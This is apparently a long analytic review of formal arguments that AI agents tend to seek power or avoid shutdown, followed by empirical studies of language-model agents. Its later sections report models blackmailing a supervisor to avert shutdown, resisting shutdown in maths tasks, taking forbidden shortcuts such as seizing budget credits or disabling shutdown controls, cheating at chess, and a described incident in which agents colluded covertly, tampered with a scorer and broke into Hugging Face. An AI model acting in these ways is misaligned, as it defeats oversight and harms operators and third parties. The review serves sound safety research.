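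Even interiority doesn't guarantee that agents will accept a large risk to gain power. If the strong position could raise an outcome's probability only from 1/3 to 0.34, the highest acceptable risk would fall to between 0.5% and 2%, depending on the agent. Thorstad asks how far agents would go to get power, and the answer depends on how much better off it would make them. Tarsney says the most interesting calculation would be how likely an agent is to seek power when it will probably fail and failure would leave it much worse off. He leaves this for later work because it requires a particular distribution of utility functions, and nobody has a well-supported one for the first superintelligent agent.

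### Two positions that no general measure can rank

All four relations leave many pairs of positions unranked. A single number for the power of any position would be more useful, if agents tended to choose positions with higher numbers. One natural candidate that Tarsney considers is the highest probability the agent could give an event (any set of outcomes), averaged over all events. He proves that neither this measure nor any other complete ranking can be even weakly convergent (Proposition 5).

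An example with three outcomes shows why. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. In the other position, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving the other two with 1/5 each.

| Agent | Strike one out | Raise one |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes exactly one outcome (utilities 1, 1, 0) | 1 | 4/5 |
| Likes exactly one outcome (utilities 1, 0, 0) | 1/2 | 3/5 |

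An agent that dislikes only one outcome can strike it out and be certain to get something it likes. If it raised the probability of a good outcome instead, the bad one would still have a 1/5 chance. An agent that likes only one outcome does better to raise that outcome's probability, because striking out another would give it at most a 1/2 chance of getting the one it likes.

Suppose 99% of possible agents dislike exactly one outcome, and each outcome is equally likely to be the disliked one. The other 1% have utilities drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. This distribution meets all three of Tarsney's conditions, and more than 99% of agents choose to strike one out. If the 99% instead like exactly one outcome, the distribution still meets the conditions, but more than 99% of agents choose to raise one.

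However a complete ranking orders these two positions, even if it ties them, some permitted distribution makes nearly all agents choose against that ranking. The same construction works with more outcomes. With ten, an agent that dislikes only one outcome gets 1 by removing it and 11/12 by raising the probability of another. An agent that likes only one outcome gets 1/9 by removing a different one and 1/4 by raising the probability of the one it likes.

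Tarsney's candidate measure scores striking out at 0.69 and raising at 0.65. Striking out also has the larger menu by area, covering 25% of the triangle compared with 16% for raising. Both measures are wrong about agents that like only one outcome. Relabelling doesn't help either, because any relabelling leaves each menu unchanged and neither menu contains the other.

The average optimal value, on which POWER is based, ranks every pair of positions, but the ranking depends on the distribution. With independent uniform utilities, striking out has an average value of 0.625 and raising has 0.6. If every agent likes exactly one outcome, striking out falls to 0.5 and raising stays at 0.6, which reverses the ranking. Turner and colleagues had already noted that POWER is sensitive to the distribution, and that one distribution gives even the shutdown state the highest possible POWER. Tarsney's result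 is stronger because his distributions treat all outcomes alike, while theirs singles out the shutdown state for reward.

Agents with different utilities want different kinds of power. An agent that is easy to please mostly wants protection from a few terrible outcomes, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the few outcomes it likes. An agent that finds about half the outcomes good and half bad mainly needs to make sure it gets one of the good ones.

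A more specific assumption about goals can restore the prediction. In the example with three outcomes, suppose each agent's utilities are scaled so that its best outcome has a utility of 1 and its worst has 0. An agent then strikes out one outcome if its utility for the middle outcome is above 1/3. If utilities are drawn independently from a uniform distribution, two-thirds of agents do this, but that figure comes from the choice of distribution and not from any general fact about power.

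### Absolute power

Agents' choices become predictable again when one option is absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Its menu is the whole triangle, so it includes every other menu. An agent with absolute power gets its favourite outcome, so it no longer matters whether the agent is easy or hard to please. In the example above, every agent prefers absolute power to raising an outcome. Every agent also prefers it to striking one out, except those that like two outcomes equally, which are indifferent.

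In their 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues prove a corresponding result for Markov decision processes. No state can have more POWER than one from which the agent can reach any state in one step and then stay there.

How much an agent would risk for absolute power depends on what it could expect otherwise. Suppose there are 100 equally likely outcomes and the agent has no influence over them. An agent that likes only one of them would accept up to a 99% risk of failure for a chance at absolute power, while an agent that dislikes only one would accept at most a 1% risk.

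Nobody will have absolute power, and Tarsney suggests that it may be impossible even in principle if outcomes include enough detail. But near-absolute power is almost as good. An agent that can bring about any outcome with 99% probability has at most 0.01 less expected utility than one with absolute power.

Tarsney also claims that the probability of choosing a position changes continuously as its menu changes, but ties can cause a jump. Suppose the alternative to absolute power is getting A for certain. An agent that likes A best is indifferent, so it chooses power half the time. Once power is slightly less than absolute, that agent always chooses A. With three outcomes and independent uniform utilities, the share of agents choosing power drops from 5/6 to about 2/3. Most agents still choose power, and the majority grows with the number of outcomes because A is then less likely to be the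 favourite.

An agent doesn't need bad intentions to be attracted to absolute power. Thorstad similarly points out that the 2021 theorem treats power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, which an agent could seek out of a selfless desire to benefit humanity. An agent that wants to cure diseases would find absolute power as useful as an agent that wants paperclips would. How it would treat people while gaining that power, or afterwards, depends on the rest of its goals.

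Tarsney expects his results to be most informative about agents with superhuman abilities and a good chance at near-absolute power. Most expected-utility maximisers would be tempted to seek such power, unless their other prospects were already very good or seeking it had very serious downsides. He expects the results to be much less informative about agents in a world of many balanced powers, where one agent's gains may depend on others giving way.

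In such a world, choices may look more like striking out and raising. For example, an agent might have to choose between joining an alliance that rules out the outcome it fears most and competing alone for a better chance at its favourite. Rivals also make a bid for absolute power less likely to succeed. An agent that already has a 60% chance of its favourite outcome, and would lose that chance if the bid failed, will make the bid only if it is more than 60% likely to succeed.

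## From a count of possible goals to a prediction about actual agents

Tarsney's results concern agents with randomly generated goals, and the earlier theorems count the rearrangements of a goal that favour power. But developers build particular systems with particular goals. If three-quarters of the goals in an orbit favour staying on, a given agent is 75% likely to have such a goal only if it is equally likely to have any goal in the orbit. Tarsney says he has not argued that the goals of real AI agents will be random or close to random.

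Thorstad argues that we can learn little about real agents from such counts. He mainly criticizes the 2021 theorem, but some of his objections also apply to Turner and Tadepalli's theorem on retargetability.

### Dreamland

Thorstad's example replaces the shutdown state in the two-room environment with a region called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state there to any other in one step but can never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, its options contain a copy of the options in either room. The 2021 theorem then implies that entering Dreamland tends to be optimal at every discount rate.

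The table shows how often entering is best for agents that care only about their long-run average reward. Rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In the middle column, each state in Dreamland has its own independent reward, while in the last column they all have the same one.

| States in Dreamland | Independent rewards | One shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary shutdown) | 24% | 24% |
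| 3 | 49% | 24% |
| 10 | 76% | 24% |
| 100 | 97% | 24% |

Thorstad poses a dilemma for defenders of the theorem. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then developers could remove the danger by teaching agents about Dreamland. A threat that is so easy to remove gives little reason to expect a catastrophe.

Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to this answer, but he thinks it gives up the kind of argument that made shutdown look unattractive. The theorem counts against shutdown because shutdown is a single state that leads only to itself. If a modeller can replace that state with a hundred others without changing what the agent does, then the number of states is not a good guide to the agent's behaviour.

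A defender could reply that we should divide outcomes the way the agent represents them. An agent with a single concept for counting sheep treats Dreamland as one outcome, however many states a modeller draws. The same agent may distinguish curing a disease, proving a theorem and filling a warehouse with paperclips. Shutdown is then one of four outcomes and is best in a quarter of the arrangements. This reply fits Turner's later view that the theorems are most interesting when applied to the concepts an agent uses to plan.

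The reply preserves the count but makes it depend on the agent. The 2021 theorem was appealing partly because it derived an incentive from the environment alone. Now the count also requires knowing how the agent divides up the world, and the division may be coarse. Suppose an agent distinguishes only between futures in which its user receives a report by Friday and futures in which the user doesn't. Once it has delivered the report, it has no reason to avoid being switched off on Saturday.

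An agent can also tell two outcomes apart without caring about the difference. For example, it may know which sheep it is counting but value all sheep equally. So the right way to divide outcomes depends on both what the agent can represent and what it values, and the theorem was supposed to work without information about the agent's values.

Dreamland is just as much of a problem for retargetability. Suppose an agent cares only about where it ends up, and can end up in any of three states outside Dreamland or any of 12 inside it. Dreamland contains four copies of the set of outside states, so the theorem gives a factor of 4 in favour of entering. The same factor holds for maximisers, satisficers and random choosers. A modeller can block the result by allowing only goals that value all 12 dream states equally, because swapping one dream state's value with an outside state's would then usually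 produce a goal that isn't allowed. But the modeller needs evidence about the agent's goals to justify that restriction.

### Goals the agent could easily have had

Thorstad also questions what an agent's permuted goals have to do with the agent. He considers an agent in the two-room environment that values shutdown at 3, both inner states of the left room at 2, both inner states of the right room at 1, and the start and the two doorways at 0. In the long run, this agent can average 3 by shutting down, 2 in the left room or 1 in the right room, so it shuts down.

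Swapping the values of shutdown and one inner state of the right room gives (1,0,0,2,2,0,1,3), which favours the right room. Swapping shutdown with an inner state of the left room gives (2,0,0,3,2,0,1,1), which favours the left room. These eight numbers have 1,680 different arrangements. For an agent that cares about its long-run average, at least one room is better than shutdown in 1,210 of them, shutdown is better than both rooms in 321, and shutdown ties with the best room in 149.

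The agent still shuts down, because it acts on the values it has and not on permutations of them. Thorstad calls the permutations "motivationally inert" for this reason.

In his 2024 paper, Thorstad considers two readings of the claim about most permutations. It could describe a single agent that is unsure of its reward function. But Thorstad points out that such an agent already takes its uncertainty into account when it maximises expected reward, so the permutations add nothing. The claim could instead mean that a slightly different design or training environment would have given the agent one of the permuted goals. On this reading, an agent that wants to shut down got that goal by luck, and developers who train many similar agents should expect many of the others to resist shutdown. The 2021 model can't support that conclusion by itself, because it includes neither training nor developers.

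Thorstad doubts that an agent could always easily have had permuted versions of its goals. Suppose he can help an old lady cross the street or rob her, and values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the values gives −100 for helping and 1 for robbing. Perhaps some people have values like that, but he doesn't think he could easily have been one of them. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 gives 24 ways to assign the values, 18 of which rank a crime highest, but the longer list of crimes makes him no more likely to commit one.

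This example works well against treating a count as a probability, but it is a weaker guide to how AI systems will turn out. We know from long experience of how people's values develop that most people would not enjoy murdering old ladies, whereas nobody has comparable experience with superintelligent systems. Thorstad argues that a superintelligence would need only imperfect moral learning and imperfect training data to conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. However, under the orthogonality thesis, an agent could reach that conclusion and still not care about it.

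An agent can perform well in training and then pursue an unintended goal elsewhere, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to harvest trees where trees were plentiful. It learned to chop them down as fast as possible, and it caused deforestation when researchers moved it to other environments. Misspecified rewards also cause unintended behaviour. One agent, rewarded for having few dry tomato plants in view, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them.

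These cases support the claim that an agent could easily have had a different goal, but not that it could easily have had any permutation of its goal. The harvesting agent still wanted to chop trees, whereas a random permutation might have made it value some arbitrary arrangement of stumps. So the relevant alternatives are goals close to what training rewarded, and the theorems don't show that most of those favour power. Some may favour it strongly, because an agent that wants to chop as many trees as possible always benefits from having more axes.

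Thorstad accepts that some misgeneralisation will occur and escape detection, but he expects less of it in capable systems trained on broad data. As an illustration, he asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and to say whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that the model understands what people would object to, but weaker evidence about what a system would do when pursuing a goal, because the model gives up nothing by answering in a conversation.

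### How much a small doubt is worth

Tarsney says an argument for catastrophic risk needs other premises besides a default tendency to seek power. These include the orthogonality thesis and the claim that developers will find it hard to be confident, before they deploy a system, that they have trained the tendency out of it. He adds that exact probabilities are in a sense beside the point, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is "more than enough to worry about".

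This is a good answer to someone who complains that the counts are imprecise. It doesn't answer Thorstad, who denies that they are probabilities of the right kind in the first place. But even a small chance that training leaves an agent's goal more or less to luck could matter. Suppose developers are 90% sure that a system has the goal they intended, which doesn't favour power. They treat the remaining 10% as an even draw from an orbit in which three-quarters of the goals do favour power. The overall chance of a goal that favours power is then

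0.1 × 0.75 = 7.5%

If 99% of the orbit favoured power instead of 75%, the estimate would rise only from 7.5% to 9.9%. If the developers reduced their doubt from 10% to 1%, the estimate would fall from 7.5% to 0.75%. A stronger theorem would therefore change the estimate much less than better evidence about training would.

Thorstad uses "designer neutrality" to mean assuming little or nothing about the people who build the system. He makes the same complaint about Benson-Tilsen and Soares, whose agent assigns a weight to the region where people live. Designers could make that weight large. But as the Bit Universe shows, this protects people only if the agent wants the same things for the region as the people there do.

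Retargetability handles this objection better than the 2021 theorem does, because permuting the retargetability parameter can describe a different training run that could have happened. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different reward functions would train different internal goals into an agent, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change their priorities. They therefore predict that advanced reinforcement learning would produce power-seeking policies under most reward functions. Thorstad replies that this goes significantly beyond what they prove. Even if they are right, developers don't choose reward functions at random, so a claim about most reward functions doesn't establish what the chosen ones would produce.

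He also objects that the models leave out moral understanding and motivation. An agent that refuses to harm people whatever goal it receives is "stubborn" in Turner and Tadepalli's sense, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it to pursue harmful outcomes. The theorem is still valid, but its conditions may not hold for an agent with firm scruples.

### The dispute over counting arguments

Thorstad's doubts are part of a wider dispute about counting arguments. A counting argument starts from the claim that a space contains many more Xs than Ys and concludes that we will probably get an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. The forum post *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives a typical example, which argues that friendly goals are a tiny part of the space of possible goals, so a superintelligence will probably have some other goal.

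The post compares this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle.

- If we choose the chord's two endpoints at random on the circle, the probability is 1/3.
- If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to the radius there, it is 1/2.
- If we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, it is 1/4.

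Each method treats its own possibilities as equally likely, so the question has no single answer until someone specifies how the chord is drawn. The theorems avoid part of this problem because a majority within every orbit doesn't depend on how likely each orbit is. But the orbits depend on what counts as one outcome, so Dreamland raises much the same difficulty with a finite list of states.

Critics of counting arguments also point out that similar reasoning would wrongly lead us to expect neural networks to overfit, meaning that they match their training examples but do badly on new ones. Suppose a network learns from 1,000 labelled pictures of cats and dogs, and then labels 100 new pictures. All 2¹⁰⁰ ways of labelling the new pictures are consistent with the old examples, but only about 1.5 in every 10¹⁷ of them get at least 90 right. Someone who treated these labellings as equally likely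 would be practically certain that the network would get fewer than 90 right, yet networks often get 90 or more.

Nora Belrose, who developed this line of criticism with Quintin Pope in 2024, rejects the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when we know of no reason to favour one. She argues that without this principle, the counting argument fails whatever we think about goals. She thinks the most plausible way to rescue the argument is to use the philosopher Michael Huemer's restricted version of the principle, which applies only to things that explain other things. A defender would then have to hold that an agent has a real inner goal that explains its behaviour. Belrose and Pope reject this too, and hold that to say an agent has a goal is to describe a pattern in what it does.

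The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies with the example of Bob, who has gone out to eat. If most of the restaurants in town are Chinese and we know nothing about Bob's tastes, it seems reasonable to assign a substantial probability that he went to a Chinese one. Such guesses are often wrong, but Carlsmith asks what the critics would use instead. He also asks what probability someone should have given overfitting before knowing how networks behave.

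Carlsmith's reply is persuasive if we know nothing else. But if we learn that Bob eats pizza every Friday and that today is Friday, the number of Chinese restaurants hardly affects our prediction of what he will eat. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much we already know about training. Belrose uses "no evidence" to describe what she concedes could be a negligible amount, so her position is closer to Carlsmith's than the phrase suggests.

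A similar exchange took place in the discussion of *Counting arguments in AI safety*. One commenter imagined every possible setting of an enormous network's weights and expected that, of the settings that would produce a superintelligence, only a vanishingly small fraction would produce a friendly one. The post's author replied with an analogy to all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse. The author expects hardly any of these organisms to have legs, since most would be little more than blobs of brain, yet a selection process that reliably produces legs isn't very hard to create.

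The author argues that we don't know how hard it is to create a process that just as reliably produces systems that won't kill us. The author still accepts counting possible goals as some evidence, but gives it less weight the more the count departs from how developers actually train systems. The commenter agreed that almost all the work is in estimating how training changes the starting odds.

### Unequal weights and simple goals

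We can calculate how strong a bias in training must be to overturn a majority. Suppose an orbit has no ties and at least *n* times as many goals that favour power as goals that don't. Suppose also that training is never more than *k* times as likely to produce one goal in the orbit as another. In the worst case, every goal that doesn't favour power gets the largest weight and every goal that does gets the smallest. Even then,

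P(goal favours power) / P(goal doesn't) ≥ *n*/*k*

The majority therefore holds under any bias smaller than *n*. With a factor of 3, a fairly mild preference for goals that favour shutdown could overturn it. With a factor of a million, training would have to favour some goals by at least a million to one. The network that labels cats and dogs reached a good result despite odds of more than 10¹⁶ to 1 against it, so a strong bias in training could overturn even a huge majority of possible goals. Bias could also make power-seeking goals more common than their share of possible goals.

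Researchers often suggest that training favors simple goals. One way to make this precise is to give each goal a weight of 2^(−*L*), where *L* is the length in bits of its shortest description. Consider an orbit in which each goal rewards one of roughly a million (2²⁰) final states, one of which is shutdown. Suppose that specifying an ordinary state takes 21 bits but specifying shutdown takes only 5. The ordinary states then have a combined weight of about 1/2, and shutdown has a weight of 1/32. The chance of a goal that rewards shutdown is therefore about 6%, compared with about one in a million if all goals had equal weight. If specifying shutdown took only 2 bits, the chance would be about a third.

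So a preference for simplicity can multiply the odds of shutdown many thousands of times and still leave its probability below one half. The outcome depends on which other goals are simple. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is short, and it gives an agent a use for unlimited resources. "Do what the user asked" is also short, at least for a system that has learned the idea from human writing. So is "get the user's approval", which can lead to the same behavior in training but different behavior later. A description can be short in one language and long in another, so the weight each goal gets depends on the concepts the system already has.

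Simplicity also appears in arguments about scheming, in which an AI system fakes good behaviour during training to gain power later. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one, whereas a system that wants what its developers want may need a more complicated goal. If training favours simple goals, it might therefore favour schemers. Carlsmith discusses this argument in *Scheming AIs* and complains that writers are often vague about what they mean by simplicity. Until someone specifies a measure of simplicity and shows that training follows it, a bias toward simple goals gives no clear reason to expect more power-seeking or less.

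### Avoiding shutdown and controlling people

Thorstad argues that even if most of the agents developers build would avoid shutdown, this wouldn't show that they would try to take control of humanity. He accuses Turner and colleagues of "premise shifting", which means proving one claim when the argument about catastrophe needs another.

He thinks their theorem most naturally supports the claim that an agent whose success would disempower humanity will probably resist being switched off. This is useful against the objection that we could always pull the plug. But it assumes that the agent already has dangerous aims, and instrumental convergence was supposed to explain why it would have them.

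An example shows how much the two claims can differ. An agent can shut down or settle in any of three rooms, and each of these four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite. People will leave it running as long as it stays out of the third room. It can accept this rule or disable the off switch and enter any room it likes.

The agent prefers staying on three-quarters of the time, but it gains from disabling the switch only if the third room is its favourite, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it can get what it wants under the rule, and even a small drawback or risk would be reason enough to leave the switch alone. With 99 rooms, of which people allow only two, 97% of agents would gain from disabling the switch. An agent that doesn't trust people to keep their word would have another reason to disable it. So the incentive to take control depends on how often the agent's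 aims conflict with what people will allow, and the theorem about shutdown doesn't measure that.

The converse also fails, since an agent can want to shut down and still want control. One example is the robot that disables its restart switch before turning itself off.

Thorstad considers two ways to get from a count of possible goals to a prediction about actual agents. One is to argue that agents need resources to keep their options open, and need to stop people from using resources to close them off. He replies, following Gallow, that removing people could also close off options, and that a bias towards preserving options isn't a bias towards making them as secure as possible. People also like to keep their options open, but hardly any would cause a catastrophe to do it.

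The other way to argue from the theorems to human disempowerment is to appeal to POWER itself, but an agent could seek POWER to drink green tea or save the whales. Thorstad (2024) borrows three senses of disempowerment from the philosopher Adam Bales. Humans are dominated if AI systems hold illegitimate power over them, incapacitated if they can no longer build flourishing lives, and disenfranchised if they lose their influence over the key decisions that shape civilisation. Thorstad argues that none of these obviously follows from the theorems. He adds that an agent that regards shutdown as best could even seek POWER by shutting itself down.

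That last point is correct only for a particular way of measuring POWER. If we are certain that the agent's values are (3,0,0,2,2,0,1,1), the formula gives shutdown a POWER of 3, the left doorway 2 and the right doorway 1, at every discount rate. If we instead average over independent uniform rewards, shutdown has the lowest POWER of any state. Thorstad's broader point doesn't depend on this case, because an agent can have a lot of POWER on either measure without taking anything from anyone.

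Retargetability is less tied to shutdown, since its two sets can contain any outcomes. A modeller could let one set contain the futures in which people keep control and the other the futures in which they lose it. The theorem would then concern human control, but it would apply only if the second set contained copies of the first, made up of outcomes that the agent distinguishes and could come to value in any order. Turner and Tadepalli don't prove this about human control. Listing many ways for people to lose control wouldn't be enough, just as listing many possible crimes doesn't show that the old lady is in danger.

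## What language-model agents show

Language models now offer some experience of how AI agents behave, which counting possible goals can't replace. A user can give a model a goal in words, connect it to software tools and watch what it does.

A good test of generality would vary four things, one at a time:

- the assigned goal, including goals that the suspected means would not help with
- the model family, so that the result doesn't depend on one developer
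- the training method, ideally by comparing versions of one model that differ in a single stage of training
- the environment, such as whether an honest route to the goal is open

None of the studies below varies all four, and the assigned goal is what they vary least.

### Blackmail and shutdown

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes how, in 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave the company's model Claude 4 access to emails at a fictional firm. The emails showed that a supervisor planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

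The researchers also tested models from other developers, and in one version they removed the assigned goal and said that the replacement system had the same goals as the current one. Most models still resorted to blackmail, according to a passage from the study quoted in a comment on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). An agent that only wants the firm to do well has no obvious reason to stop a better system with the same aims from taking over. Some models doubted the description of the replacement, which would give such an agent a reason to resist. Others asserted that self-preservation was critical. The researchers suspected a mixture of causes.

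In a simpler setting, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies AI risks, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. By Thorstad's account, the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of runs when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else.

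Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who work on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argue that unclear instructions explain much of the effect. They built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of several conditions:

| Condition | Runs with immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
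| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown requested only after the task is finished | 100% |

The 7% makes resistance look more common than it was, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure. In many of the other runs, the model tried to submit the answers early or save its work. It also often suggested in its written reasoning that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 of their runs too. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week replication with o4-mini, found resistance in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions and in none with the clearer ones. Palisade's attempts to clarify the instructions had not entirely removed the resistance, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda found Palisade's wording less effective than theirs in their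 own environment.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that the models placed a high final value on survival, but much weaker evidence against instrumental reasoning. Telling a model that shutdown matters more than the maths changes its goal, just as a large enough penalty for harming the engineer made the chess robot accept being unplugged. An agent that reasons well about means should resist shutdown when only the maths counts, and comply when shutdown counts for more or when it has finished the maths.

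In the post's discussion, one author drew a related distinction between "narrow" instrumental convergence, where a model avoids shutdown because it would interrupt the current task, and "general" instrumental convergence, where training has left the model inclined to preserve itself whatever its task. He thinks the narrow kind is enough to explain the results. A commenter replied that the original argument needs only the narrow kind, because a model that works out in each new session that staying on is useful will still avoid shutdown under most goals. The author answered that developers could then write a constraint into each session's instructions and tell the model to prioritize it. So they disagree less about the experiment than about whether such constraints will keep working.

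Every run used the same kind of task, which is the bigger limit on how far the results generalise. Changing the priority given to shutdown can show whether a model will give up maths problems, but not whether models with other goals would also avoid shutdown. Thorstad adds that nothing harmful depended on the outcome, and that once the instructions mentioned shutdown, most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4.

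### Shortcuts in ordinary work

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), the broadest of these tests on 2026 models, varies the environment much more carefully. It gives ten models seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the model has to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall. It can request more money or take credits from another team without the required approval. In two others, the shortcut is to interfere with controls that would shut down a machine or a training run.

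Each task had eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times, for 1,680 runs in all. Models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. The table shows how many of the 210 runs of each version used the shortcut.

| Version | Runs in which the model took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden but useful, official route open | 4 |
| Baseline, but with monitoring | 6 |
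| Baseline, but the task is critical | 4 |
| Critical task with existential framing | 3 |
| Policy on the shortcut is vague | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The most informative comparison is between the two permitted versions, which have the same rules. The model almost never takes the shortcut when it no longer helps. Blocking the official route has the largest effect on how often the model takes the shortcut, while more dramatic language has almost none. In most of the cases researchers confirmed on review, the model had tried the official route before taking the shortcut.

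This is good evidence that usefulness affects what these models do, but weaker evidence of convergence. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledge that showing a behaviour to be useful for a task doesn't establish that it serves many final goals. For example, when the task is to save a training run from termination, disabling the shutdown controls is useful because the assignment is to keep something running, so the incentive is specific to that task. Three of the seven tasks also produced 85% of the cases. Because the tasks differ in both goal and environment, we can't tell whether the goals or the available tools made those three different.

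Cheating at chess raises the same difficulty. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which agents playing a strong chess program sometimes altered the board in their favour, especially after learning that they couldn't win by normal play. An altered chessboard, like the chess robot's books, is useful only for chess, but experimenters often treat this kind of behaviour as a sign of power-seeking.

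### Versions of the same model

InstrumentalEval, a 2025 benchmark, has 76 written scenarios in six categories, including evading shutdown, copying oneself and hiding unwanted behaviour. Another language model judges whether each response shows the behaviour. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used the benchmark to follow one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its later training.

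The model showed the behaviour in 25.0% of scenarios after learning to imitate example answers, and in 38.2% after training on pairs of better and worse answers. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. The rate peaked at 46.1% early in this stage and fell to 11.8% by the end. In a larger model from the same family, the rate fell from 35.5% after the imitation stage to 22.4% at the end.

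The fall is better supported than the rise. Between the imitation stage and the finished 7B model, 13 scenarios stopped producing the behaviour and 3 started. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The peak is the highest of many measurements, so part of its height may be due to chance. The main judge also agreed with a second one on only 55% of the responses at the peak. Alparslan and colleagues cut each response off at 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text), so if the later versions reasoned longer before answering, less of their answers may have reached the judge.

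It is also unclear what the benchmark measures. In one scenario, a model is organising a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt. The model is asked for its plans, including steps people might not notice, and whether it would consider subtle approaches. A model that describes such steps may just be answering the question, and it takes no action either way.

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, test models for self-preservation without asking about their motives. They show a model the test scores of two systems and ask whether the newer one should replace the older one. The model answers once in the role of the older system and once in the role of the newer one. Its self-preservation rate is how often it chooses both to keep the older system when playing the older one and to install the newer system when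 playing the newer one.

Across 23 models and 1,000 scenarios, the rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. A model that tossed a coin in each role would score 25%, but it would also vote against itself in both roles 25% of the time, which Migliarini and colleagues describe as extremely rare, so the bias is real. Role-play could still cause it, because a model told to play the newer system could argue for that system without wanting to survive. The rate falls when the prompt describes the successor as a continuation of the same system and rises when it describes the two as competitors. Either role-play or a concern for survival would explain this pattern well.

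### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published in August, presents the findings of an outside investigation by the evaluation group METR. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep separate had found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

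In the ExploitGym test, an agent must break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they could produce the data without breaking in. But they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They then organised large projects to deceive or tamper with the scorer, and the attack grew out of these projects. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the main motive seemed to be to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. Cotra similarly told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that the agents kept coordinating after they had found the answers.

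Unlike most of the experiments, the incident involved real systems and several of the means on Bostrom's list. The agents sought information because it would help them pass. Greenblatt (2026) writes, in a summary with the same title as the full report, that some also joined the attack to obtain infrastructure or credentials they could share. These are resources in the ordinary sense, and no prompt suggested them.

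Some agents, however, did not try to survive and deliberately ended their own runs to learn how the scorer would respond. Some of the agents in these experiments already expected the scorer to disqualify them, so they had little to lose. But an agent that cares only about its own score also has no reason to help others after its run ends. The agents may have cared about the group's success or copied how people behave in teams.

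The incident provides little evidence about how other goals would have affected the agents, because all or nearly all of them had tasks from the same test. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation* argues that this test was unusually likely to cause trouble. Its instructions were to hack, and by the commenter's reading of the report, roughly 30% to 40% of its target programs were impossible to break into as intended. The evidence is also limited because the investigators relied heavily on AI systems to read the records and couldn't run the internal OpenAI model responsible for most of the activity.

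### Three explanations

These behaviours could come from instrumental reasoning, in which a model recognises that an action serves its goal and takes it for that reason. They could also be imitation, since people have written many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off, and the model may be continuing that familiar kind of text. A third possibility is that training rewarded models for finishing tasks and left them with a habit of pushing past obstacles.

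The explanations predict different things when the goal changes:

| Change | Instrumental reasoning | Imitation of human text | Reward for finishing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new goal that the same means serves | Behaviour continues | Continues if the story stays the same | Continues if the goal resembles a training task |
| A goal that the means doesn't serve | Stops | Continues if the story stays the same | Stops, unless the means still earns a pass |
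| No assigned goal, only a threat | Stops, unless the model has a goal of its own | Continues | Mostly stops |
| A goal that shutdown would achieve | Model seeks shutdown | Model may resist anyway | Model seeks shutdown if that counts as finishing |

The finding that models blackmailed without an assigned goal fits imitation best, though a model that valued survival for its own sake would do the same. Imitation explains the office results less well, because behavior there depended heavily on how useful the shortcut was and not on whether the language was dramatic. It could still have contributed, since models learned from human text how people get around obstacles.

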